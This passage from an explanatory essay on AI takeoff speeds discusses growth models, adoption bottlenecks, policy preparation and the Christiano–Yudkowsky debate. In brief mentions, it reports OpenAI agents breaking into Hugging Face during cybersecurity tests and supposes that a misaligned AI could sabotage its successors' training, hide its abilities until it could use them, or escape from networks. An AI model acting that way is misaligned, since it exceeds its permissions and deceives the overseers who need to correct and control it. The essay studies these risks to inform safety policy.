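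People could investigate this incident while they were still doing much of the AI research. If Shlegeris is right, such warnings should lead to more work on alignment, but they do not guarantee that the work will succeed. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee. As AI takes over more research, people may also lose the opportunities and expertise they need to find faults, and a misaligned system could sabotage the training of its successors. If a new model arrives every few weeks, a company might still be investigating one model's behaviour while that model's successor is designing the next.

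### What later AI can and cannot fix

A sceptic might answer that most of this preparation is unnecessary, because a superintelligent AI with bad goals will take over and nothing else will matter, while one with good goals can solve the remaining problems better than people can today. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. For example, if AI will soon make drug discovery much faster, spending more now on searching for drugs by hand has limited value. They also think advanced nanotechnology will probably come late enough for later AI to help manage it.

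Other problems may arrive before an AI that can help with them. One of their examples is "epistemic disruption", meaning damage to people's ability to work out what is true and make good decisions. They worry about the persuasive falsehoods and stubborn ideologies that Dai and Kokotajlo feared, but also that AI could make people too suspicious. People who think any AI can argue for anything may ignore good advice when events are moving too fast for them to judge it unaided. Institutions may also dismiss important discoveries because an AI made them.

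MacAskill and Moorhouse still expect AI to improve reasoning overall. In one experiment they cite, short conversations with the language model GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. AI could also check facts and make better forecasts than people.

Trust in such tools takes time to develop, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an AI forecaster could earn it through a record of accurate predictions. If those predictions take a year to check, the forecaster can't build that record during a six-month takeoff. So although a fast takeoff would give manipulators less time to win followers, the public would also have less time to learn which AI advisers to believe.

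Some solutions are available only before the intelligence explosion. Suppose the United States and China each think they have some chance of gaining complete control of the future. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent share of power and resources to a 20 percent chance of everything, so they could agree in advance that the winner will share. Once one side has won, it has little reason to make such a deal. Similarly, nearly everyone within a country may support limits on concentrated power until it becomes clear who would benefit from the concentration.

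MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters could not easily use the best public models. Governments need time to write new rules for buying software and protecting secrets, and to train staff. During an intelligence explosion, getting good AI advice a few months sooner could make a large difference.

AI might also speed up politics directly, for instance by helping people with opposing views find common ground. Chan and colleagues cite some experimental evidence for this possibility. Faster politics would shorten one of the slowest parts of the adaptation lag. But people would still have to trust the AI as a mediator, and a state that expects to win outright may not want a compromise.

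### Preparing before the explosion starts

Chan and colleagues conclude that governments should prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in, because they cannot wait for an intelligence explosion and then make policy at the normal pace. Their recommendations fall into three groups.

AI companies use their newest systems internally before releasing them, so research could speed up a great deal without outsiders knowing. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report to governments and independent auditors how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing and what incidents have occurred. Governments could also place auditors inside companies, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at nuclear plants.

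The second group would give governments ways to steer or constrain the explosion. They could require companies to meet safety conditions before expanding automated research, and to run some of it on networks with no outside connection, which would make it harder to steal model weights and harder for an AI to escape. Governments could also prepare ways to pause particular projects, and GovAI's summary of the paper mentions a speed limit on the growth of AI abilities. Chan and colleagues warn that badly written rules could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one.

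The third group, adaptation, includes emergency plans for events such as mass unemployment or a loss of control over AI, and better medical defences against biological attacks. Governments would use AI to respond faster, under safeguards to keep this use lawful, and citizens would get AI tools to detect and challenge abuses. These safeguards can take years to set up, so Chan and colleagues want work on many of them to start now.

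A fast takeoff might make such policies easier to pass, because sudden progress is hard to ignore. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that the Trump administration, which had mostly left AI companies alone, changed its approach in response to Anthropic's model Mythos. These cases show that rapid progress can get people's attention before an intelligence explosion is under way.

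But attention is useful only if enough time remains to act on it. Developing tools to verify an international agreement may take longer than the intelligence explosion. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also warns that rapid progress could push alarmed governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

Gradual progress has the opposite problem, because people may accept each small step without asking where the steps lead. Suppose a regulator reviews a new model only if it is at least 50 percent better than the last one, and each new model is 20 percent better. After ten releases, AI is about six times as capable, and the regulator has never held a review. Each release that causes no disaster also makes the next one look safer. So the extra time in a slow takeoff may do little good unless something prompts people to use it.

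MacAskill and Moorhouse call this the "boiling the frog" problem. They suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. The regulator in the example could similarly compare each model with a fixed starting point. It would then hold a review at the third release, when AI is 73 percent better than at that point.

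A trigger still needs a good measure, and Chan and colleagues admit that the start of an intelligence explosion is hard to define precisely. Any measure can also change quickly. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. A government that waited for such a figure to reach 50 percent before drafting its response might have only a few months left, or less if progress was speeding up.

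## The view that adoption, not capability, sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people and organisations will set the pace at which AI changes the world, whereas warnings about a fast takeoff usually assume that the world changes faster when AI improves faster. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects depend mostly on how fast organisations, laws and working habits change around it. They also call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI.

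When the three researchers announced STABL, a new research organisation, they contrasted their view with two others. Many heads of AI companies think superintelligence will overcome any obstacle between a discovery and its effects. Some of the industry's strongest critics agree, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. People who hold the second view treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and try to limit AI wherever it would disrupt them.

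In medicine, people who hold the first view expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon, while those who hold the second reply that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow, but ask whether computer simulation could do some of the testing and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

### What changed after 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the original version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, rejected the idea of a fast takeoff, and thought people could keep control of AI without drastic policies. Resilience was already their main answer to catastrophic risks.

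They have since become more worried about how ready society is. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan said of preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track". By November 2026, he and his co-authors were calling resilience neglected and saying that institutions need serious reform. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* similarly complains that people have detailed plans for building and aligning AI but rarely discuss how to prepare society for it.

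They also pay more attention to AI that improves itself, which the original essay barely discussed. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that they did not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI. Measuring progress towards self-improvement is now the first item on STABL's research agenda. Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with most forecasts of an intelligence explosion, but they want early warning if they are wrong.

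### Four steps from invention to effect

The argument divides the path from research to social change into four steps: invention, product, adoption and reorganisation.

Invention means developing new methods that make AI more capable, such as large language models. Narayanan thinks researchers slow this step by crowding into the same few approaches.

A company then has to turn the method into a product. Benchmarks can make this look easier than it is. An AI system can pass the bar exam, but legal work differs from answering exam questions, and a system that is usually right may still be too unreliable for a court filing. Self-driving cars took decades to develop, partly because they had to learn from driving on real roads. Narayanan expects more of AI to depend on learning from real-world use, now that it has learned most of what it can from the internet. If so, slow adoption also slows the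 growth of AI's abilities.

Next, people have to decide to use the product and learn how. Narayanan's slides cite an estimate that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI made those hours 25 percent more productive, overall labour productivity would rise by less than 1 percent.

In the last step, reorganisation, employers rearrange work and governments change laws. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, according to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, which summarises research by the economist Paul David. To get the full benefit, owners had to redesign factories built around a single steam engine.

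Predictions based only on AI's abilities can also underestimate how long jobs will last. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades.

Speeding up one step does little if the others take most of the time. Suppose invention takes 12 months, product development 6, adoption 24 and reorganisation 60, for a total of 102 months. If AI makes invention ten times as fast, the total falls by about 11 percent, to 91 months. Even instant invention would leave 90 months. In general, if a step takes up a share *s* of the total time and becomes *k* times as fast, the new total is the old total multiplied by 1 − *s* + *s*/*k*.

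The main dispute is whether the later steps are slow for AI. People who think they are fast often point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this shows how many people were curious, and that ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent.

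But the ChatGPT example also shows that adoption can happen quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to use a thinking model, use of these models rose dramatically. Users didn't have to learn anything, because the company had changed the default. Adoption may be slow where people have to rearrange their work but fast where a company updates a product they already use. This is a problem for resilience to manipulation, since a single update could make a chatbot with millions of users more manipulative.

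The adoption figures are also from 2025 or earlier, before the AI agents of 2026. An agent that can do a whole job may need less from its users than a chatbot does. Sarma and colleagues describe an argument that very capable AI could adapt to each workplace and solve the problems that delay its own adoption. If so, the history of electricity is a poor guide to AI adoption, because electric motors could not help redesign the factory.

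### Money, authority and reform

If the steps after invention are the slow ones, governments can do a lot of good by helping defenders use what already exists. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people have many chances to intervene during the long process between an invention and its effects, so they need not "fret as much about the speed of capability development".

Defenders need authority as well as money for staff and tools. A hospital's security team may know how to fix a dangerous flaw but still need permission to take a system offline. Some obstacles, such as those in drug trials, can only be removed through institutional reform. Narayanan would also spend more on training workers and teaching people about AI, and would protect a free press and fair labour markets, which he regards as part of the best defence against catastrophe.

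Like Toner, he opposes relying on nonproliferation, in his case because he thinks it makes shocks more sudden when they come. Defenders who have never faced a weaker version of an attack have had no chance to practise. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that work even when attackers have good AI.

Most of these measures are useful at any takeoff speed, but institutions would have time to improve them in a slow takeoff, while in a fast one society may have to rely mainly on the defences it had at the start. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend investments that make sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as government expertise in testing AI.

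### When capability and diffusion move at different speeds

Sarma and colleagues describe what happens when AI's abilities grow quickly but spread slowly, and the reverse. The table adds the cases in which they grow and spread quickly, or do both slowly.

| | Slow diffusion | Fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow capability growth** | Institutions have the most time to adapt, but may see little reason to hurry | Modest improvements reach many people quickly and can change the economy in plain sight |
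| **Fast capability growth** | AI improves rapidly inside laboratories while life outside looks much the same | Attackers, companies and the public all get powerful new abilities within a short time |

Kokotajlo's worry about persuasion tools mostly belongs in the top right, because even weak tools can do damage once millions of people use them. The bottom right puts the most pressure on institutions, but everyone can at least see that something is happening.

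The bottom left is the most awkward case for the adoption view. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find it especially concerning because outsiders can see little of what AI can do until a company decides to release it. Narayanan suggests a measure for each of the four steps: benchmarks for invention, studies of whether products help their users, surveys of adoption, and economic statistics. If a company keeps its best models to itself, the last three may barely change, and outsiders can run benchmarks only on the models they can get. During an 18-month takeoff, a yearly survey of businesses would happen only once or twice.

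The reports that Chan and colleagues want from companies would be most useful if they drew on records of things like how much code AI writes, because researchers' impressions can be wrong. In a 2025 trial by METR that Sarma and colleagues cite, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. AI has improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools, but the programmers' mistaken belief is still a reason to check what people report. Even an accurate measure of automation can mislead, because a company may need more automation just to keep progress at its current pace.

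Slow diffusion limits mass manipulation in this case, but it does not prevent theft of the model, misuse by insiders or misbehaviour by the model. It would also protect outside defenders less than it seems to, because they would be working with weaker AI while attackers might still obtain the best tools.

Sarma and colleagues recommend linking different policies to different evidence. Governments can wait for signs of job losses before starting some retraining programmes, but they should base security measures on what AI systems have been shown to do, even before release. This is an important exception to Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to focus on the stage at which people use AI. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to improve quickly and institutions to change slowly. That is close to the bottom-left case, although wide access to capable models would let outsiders see more of what was coming.

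### Attackers, laboratories and slow defences

Attackers such as criminal gangs can use new AI tools without retraining a profession or persuading a regulator. They therefore get nearly the full benefit of faster invention, while the institutions they attack may still need years to reorganise.

Unreliable AI is also more useful to attackers than to most institutions. A hospital cannot use a tool that works one time in ten. But if an attacker uses it on 22 targets, and each attempt independently has a one-in-ten chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.9<sup>22</sup>, or about 90 percent. Failed attempts may alert defenders, but many attackers can accept that risk.

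Sarma and colleagues report Narayanan and Kapoor's reply that technical ability alone does not decide whether attackers gain an advantage, because attackers face practical barriers too. A thief who breaks into a bank's computers still has to move the money without getting caught. Defenders can also use AI. These points make a sudden collapse of security less likely, but they don't show that the barriers slow attackers as much as they slow defenders.

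The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, but for nearly the opposite reason. It argues that defenders cannot safely slow down, because AI is not normal and adversaries are speeding up their attacks. It also argues that gradual early effects would not show that AI will continue to resemble earlier technologies. This is right, since a slow start is compatible with both views. The case for strengthening defenders is also stronger if attackers can move quickly.

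A laboratory can also use its own models immediately, because it has no customers to persuade and its staff already know how the models work. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's account, in which AI improves through constant contact with real users, with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. If a company can develop superintelligence that way, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to slow takeoff.

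Narayanan and Kapoor answered in 2025 that AI cannot remove obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design. This is a good argument against expecting an overnight economic transformation, but a model can be dangerous without one. They also argued that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Yet the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking cybersecurity tests. Such tests could count as a kind of deployment, but then deployment begins well before release, and outsiders have fewer chances to intervene than the four steps suggest.

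Their newer answer is that AI still struggles with open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models. The rapid rise in automated research at Anthropic does not contradict this result, because AI can complete many research tasks without being good at choosing which questions to study. But AI may speed up research a great deal without doing everything well. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement.

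Finally, measures that build resilience also spread slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that reforming institutions is hard, citing air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. A five-year reform that begins at the start of an 18-month takeoff will finish three and a half years after the takeoff ends.

The natural reply is to start work on defences now. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction, and money or political pressure might make institutions change faster. But if institutions can change quickly when they try, AI might also transform the economy sooner than the adoption view predicts, and if they can't, many defences will be late.

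Starting with defences that only a few organisations need to adopt could ease this tension. Getting the companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders should be easier than reorganising every hospital. Even a software fix that one company can write for everyone often depends on millions of users installing it.

Slowing AI down could give the other defences time to catch up, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that slower change can provide valuable time. They object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, and give the example of resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

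## What would make takeoff fast or slow

If an AI company can use its own models to build better ones, slow adoption elsewhere does little to delay takeoff. Better models do more AI research, which produces still better models. The speed of takeoff depends largely on how strong this feedback loop is and on whether research runs short of something else it needs, such as computer chips.

### The feedback loop

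The usual model of the loop comes from the economist Charles Jones, who described in 1995 how research effort turns into better technology. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* applies this model to AI, with *A* standing for the efficiency of AI software. Software is more efficient when it takes less computing to train a model of a given ability. Between 2019 and 2026, better methods cut the training needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of about 700.

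Two exponents determine how progress changes over time. λ is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. If it is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. β is how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy improvements run out.

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. If software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, then research effort rises in proportion to *A*, and

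d*A*/d*t* = *c*·*A*<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

where *c* is a constant that sets the starting speed. Dividing by *A* gives a growth rate of *c*·*A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β exceeds 1. Each doubling of *A* takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before.

The table shows what happens if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 6 months.

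| | β = 0.5 (*r* = 2) | β = 1 (*r* = 1) | β = 1.2 (*r* = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second doubling | 4.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Third doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 7.9 months |
| Tenth doubling | 8 days | 6 months | 21 months |
| All ten (about a thousandfold gain) | 20 months | 5 years | 10 years |

When β is 0.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than about 20 months, however many there are. Taken literally, this means the software becomes infinitely good in under two years.

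The infinity comes from assuming that λ, β and *c* never change and that research needs only software and a fixed set of chips. By the formula, the twentieth doubling would take six hours and the thirtieth eleven minutes. Nobody could test an improvement to a large AI model that quickly, so the formula is useful only until some other limit takes over.

Some of those limits are in the software. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. AI may also be good at improving only part of the process. If training consists of two steps that each take half of the computing, eliminating the computing for one step only halves the total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the likely result a "growth spurt", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the other step. A spurt could still be dangerous,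 since seven doublings would make software more than a hundred times as efficient.

### Whether the loop is strong enough

If software and research effort both grow at steady rates, *r* is roughly the first growth rate divided by the second. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that both have tripled each year, which puts *r* at about 1, on the dividing line. But the estimates it lists for yearly software improvement range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold. If research effort tripled each year, the tenfold estimate gives an *r* of about 2, while a 2.5-fold estimate for the largest models gives about 0.83. We therefore can't tell from the historical data whether a thousandfold gain would take 20 months or ten years, even if AI did all the research.

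AI does not yet do all the research, so the paper also considers how much each improvement in AI helps researchers. It measures AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. If *r* is 1, each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15 percent for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in 2026. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive, and the paper assumes that AI had almost no effect on their productivity in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, and according to the paper, the engineers probably overestimated the gain. The paper concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough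 to sustain an acceleration by itself, but is getting stronger and might cross the threshold soon.

This conclusion is sensitive to its assumptions. If *r* is 2, the threshold falls to about 8 percent, and a gain of 9 percent would exceed it. The average may also hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added 19 percent. On the other hand, if AI only doubled the engineers' productivity, the average gain is just over 4 percent per point. Faster engineering also does not speed up the rest of research by the same amount.

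Another, slower loop is economic. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. In the paper's equations, the strengths of the loops add together, so a software loop that would die out by itself might still contribute to an acceleration when combined with the economic loop.

### What research needs besides AI

AI researchers usually have more ideas than they can test. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* explains that they can't tell in advance which changes will work, so they train a new model with each change and see whether it does better. This takes a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. A million automated researchers with no extra chips might therefore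 spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

How much this matters depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Davidson's model uses a standard economic formula for questions like this. If *L* is the amount of research labour, *K* is the computing available for experiments, and both have equal weight, progress is proportional to

(½*L*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*K*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

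where ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. The table shows how much faster research goes if labour increases but computing does not.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the limiting case) | 3.2 times as fast | 10 times | No limit |
| −0.5 | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| −2 | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson chose −0.5 because it fits the most similar cases in economics. But nobody has a good estimate for AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the economists who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate it from past changes in the prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive.

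People who expect a fast takeoff reply that AI can get more out of the same chips. Good researchers have "research taste", the ability to choose experiments that pay off and learn from the results. If AI develops better taste than any human, each experiment will be worth more. Companies could also move to kinds of research that need less computing.

However, some improvements only help very large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme example in which better software helps only as long as there is enough computing power for training to use it. In that case, if a company stopped adding chips, its AI would eventually stop improving, no matter how good its methods became. Real AI research is less extreme, but one study the paper cites found that software has been improving faster for the largest models than for small ones.

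The tasks that AI can't do also affect the speed of takeoff, because they slow research just as slow adoption delays the effects of an invention. The missing skill might be research taste, although Chan and colleagues note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI can already predict which of two research ideas will score better, sometimes more accurately than human experts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has long argued that current models are less useful than they seem because they lack basic learning abilities. He repeats this point in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), but still expects superintelligence by 2030.

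AI may therefore become superhuman at problems with clear scores, such as making code run faster, long before it can find new ways for models to learn. Gains in software efficiency could then accelerate while the abilities that matter most in the wider world improve slowly. But the gap could also close suddenly if an AI system trying to raise a test score discovered a method that lets models learn on the job.

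Data could also limit the speed of takeoff. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what looks like progress in methods is really progress in data. Companies can make only limited gains by filtering their existing data better, but AI could help create new practice tasks for models to learn from.

A new method may take months to have its full effect, because someone has to train a model with it. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added this delay to its takeoff model and found that it made very fast takeoffs less likely. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, if no doubling can take less than three months because training takes that long, ten doublings take about 34 months instead of 20. The delay does not affect every improvement, since a company can make an existing model cheaper to run without retraining it.

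Physical production is the slowest input. Astral Codex Ten compares the problem to taking the plans for a stealth bomber to ancient Rome. Even if the Romans understood the plans, they would have to build up the coal, oil, steel, aluminium and microchip industries before they could start on the plane. A very intelligent AI might design a better chip in a day and then have to wait years for a factory to be built. It could look for ways to adapt existing factories or build robots, but nobody knows how much time that would save.

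Politics can hold up construction too. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

If the software loop is strong, slow factories may delay the effects of superintelligence but will not prevent its development. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who expect human-level AI soon but aren't very worried about it are counting on that delay being long. She suggests measuring takeoff by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, AI would produce in one calendar year. This measure works well for dangers that require new machines, but less well for manipulation or hacking, which mostly need software.

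Ege Erdil has argued that a shortage of computing power could slow automated research. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), another of Patel's podcasts, he still put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20 percent.

### Davidson's compute-based model

Davidson's 2023 report combines several of these inputs to estimate how long it will take to get from AI that could do 20 percent of human work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. His main variable is effective compute, the computing used to train a model, adjusted for better software. A model trained with twice the computing and twice as efficient software has four times the effective compute. He assumes more effective compute makes AI more capable.

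The model then works roughly as follows:

1. Impressive early AI persuades investors to pay for larger training runs.
2. AI takes over part of the research on software and chips, in proportion to what it can do.
3. Effective compute grows faster, so AI can take over more of the research.
4. The formula with ρ limits how much the extra AI labour helps while other inputs are scarce.

The length of takeoff depends heavily on how much more effective compute full automation needs than 20 percent automation. Davidson's estimates run from 10 times to a billion times, with the most weight around 10,000 times. The range is wide because nobody knows how much harder the last tasks will be for AI than the first ones.

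One of Davidson's calculations shows why the loop could become so strong. Suppose 20,000 people work on AI software and take two years to double its efficiency, which is 40,000 years of work. He assumes that by the time human-level AI arrives, a doubling will be 100 times harder and take 4 million years of work. But training a model takes far more computing than running it, so a company could run about 100 million copies with a tenth of the computing that trained the model. Together, the copies could do the work in about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to about a month.

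The calculation assumes that 100 million AI researchers can work together without getting in each other's way. Davidson's full model includes a penalty for such interference and the limits on other inputs. His central estimate was about three years to go from 20 percent to full automation, and at most another year to reach superintelligence.

Astral Codex Ten found that most changes to the model's settings shifted the dates but still produced an intelligence explosion. Preventing the explosion usually required assuming that extra researchers were almost useless or that bottlenecks were overwhelming. The model's "conservative" settings also prevented it, but Astral Codex Ten could not identify which of the other settings was responsible. Because the model has about sixteen main parameters and fifty smaller ones, it is more useful for seeing which assumptions matter than for predicting a date.

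It also assumes that today's methods will keep working. If someone discovers a completely different way to build AI, estimates based on how much computing power current methods need will be of little use.

### The stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, built a model that covers research skills in more detail. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) divides the process into three stages.

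In the first stage, AI automates coding. This stage ends with an "automated coder", which can replace a company's entire coding staff. Humans still choose the experiments, so research is not yet fully automatic. The speed-up also depends on how much time researchers had been spending on code and how much on waiting for computers.

In the second stage, AI improves its research taste until it matches the best human researcher and makes all the others unnecessary. This stage will be shorter if the automated coder starts with better taste.

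The third stage is the intelligence explosion. AI improves its own research taste, which helps it find better methods, which improve its taste further. Faster coding matters less because the company is short of computing power for experiments. Progress now depends on whether taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of ability can take less time than the last without any extra chips. This is the same comparison as between λ and β, except that the benefit comes from better researchers instead of more of them. If taste improves too slowly, the explosion dies down until the company gets more computing power.

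The model's simulations include both fast and slow takeoffs. In some, it takes only months to get from an AI that can do all AI research to superintelligence. In the model, superintelligence means AI whose lead over the best humans, in nearly all mental work, is twice as large as the best humans' lead over a typical professional.

The model gave a 43 percent chance that superintelligence would arrive within three years of the automated coder. Eli Lifland, one of its creators, judged the chance to be 60 percent, partly because the model leaves out automated chip design and production.

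A more basic weakness was how the original model predicted the arrival of the automated coder. It used METR's "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. As AI improves, each doubling of the time horizon may need less progress than the one before. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing the assumption about this could move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

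In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues acknowledged the problem and added other ways to predict the date. They prefer to estimate how much AI already speeds up programmers and project that forward. This is closer to the quantity the model needs, but it relies on programmers' reports of their own productivity, which can be wrong. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues tried to work out in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) why even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance to the speed-up they now thought was happening.

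### The Christiano and Yudkowsky debate

Before these models existed, people mostly argued about takeoff by analogy. The best-known exchange was between Christiano and Yudkowsky in late 2021, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises it.

Christiano reasoned that anyone who can build an extraordinary machine could probably have built a slightly worse one a little earlier. He therefore expected that well before AI became overwhelmingly powerful, it would be doing a lot of valuable work, investors would be spending enormous sums on it, and the economy would be growing unusually fast. He also expected governments to have some warning, although competition between countries and companies would make AI hard to control.

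Yudkowsky thought that life might look fairly normal until shortly before the end, because regulators might keep weaker AI out of the economy and a power-seeking AI might hide its abilities until it could use them. He also doubted that a weaker version of a powerful technology always comes first. Before the first atomic bomb, nobody had built a bomb that worked on the same principle and was a tenth as destructive. Similarly, the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each roughly quadrupled the number of neurons, but only the second led to science and spaceships.

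Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science, so it could easily have missed small changes that would have made them much better at it. He argued that AI companies are trying to make their products useful and would not miss such easy improvements for long. Yudkowsky partly accepted this, but still thought general intelligence could bring many abilities at once.

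They also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano said AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky answered that the mediocre version might come only a month earlier. He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average but grows explosively if it produces 1.001.

In the simple growth model, crossing the line makes much less difference at first than it does in a chain reaction. With λ at 1 and a first doubling of 6 months, ten doublings take about 62 months if β is 1.01 and 58 months if it is 0.99. Tiny differences add up quickly in a chain reaction because it can go through thousands of generations in a very short time, but a generation of AI takes months. This supports Christiano's view, unless a single discovery suddenly makes the loop much stronger.

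Events since the debate have mostly matched Christiano's account of how AI would develop. AI that is moderately useful for AI research has existed for years, which counts against Yudkowsky's suggestion of a gap of only a month. Investment has risen sharply, and leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion by late 2025, which was growing roughly fourfold a year. The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily as companies have used more computing power, and there is no sign so far of a single "secret sauce".

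The economy, however, looks more as Yudkowsky expected. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 business executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. World output is not close to doubling in four years. The economic warning that Christiano expected has therefore been weak. Slow adoption explains much of this, whereas Yudkowsky had emphasised regulation and deception.

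In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Patel, Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth. Mowshowitz adds that, apart from the timing, Christiano's picture is close to the one he might have given in 2016.

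If superintelligence arrives that soon, world output will not have doubled over a four-year period beforehand. The takeoff could then count as fast by Christiano's economic test, even though AI's contribution to research grew gradually. It would count as slow only if physical limits such as factory capacity slowed economic growth for several more years.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it hard to agree on a bet because both expected fairly steady progress in the near term. They eventually bet on when AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, but Yudkowsky thought an early win only slightly more likely than Christiano did, so the result could provide little evidence about takeoff.

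They still disagree about what people can predict from steady progress. The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that language models had improved smoothly on a test of predicting text, but nobody could have told from the scores when the models would become useful. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in things people care about more, such as money earned or jobs done. His reply is fair for the economy, where people can measure AI's effects as they grow. It is less reassuring for a dangerous ability that nobody has tested for, because a company may learn which model has it only after someone has used that ability.

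## What measurements and forecasts say about the current pace

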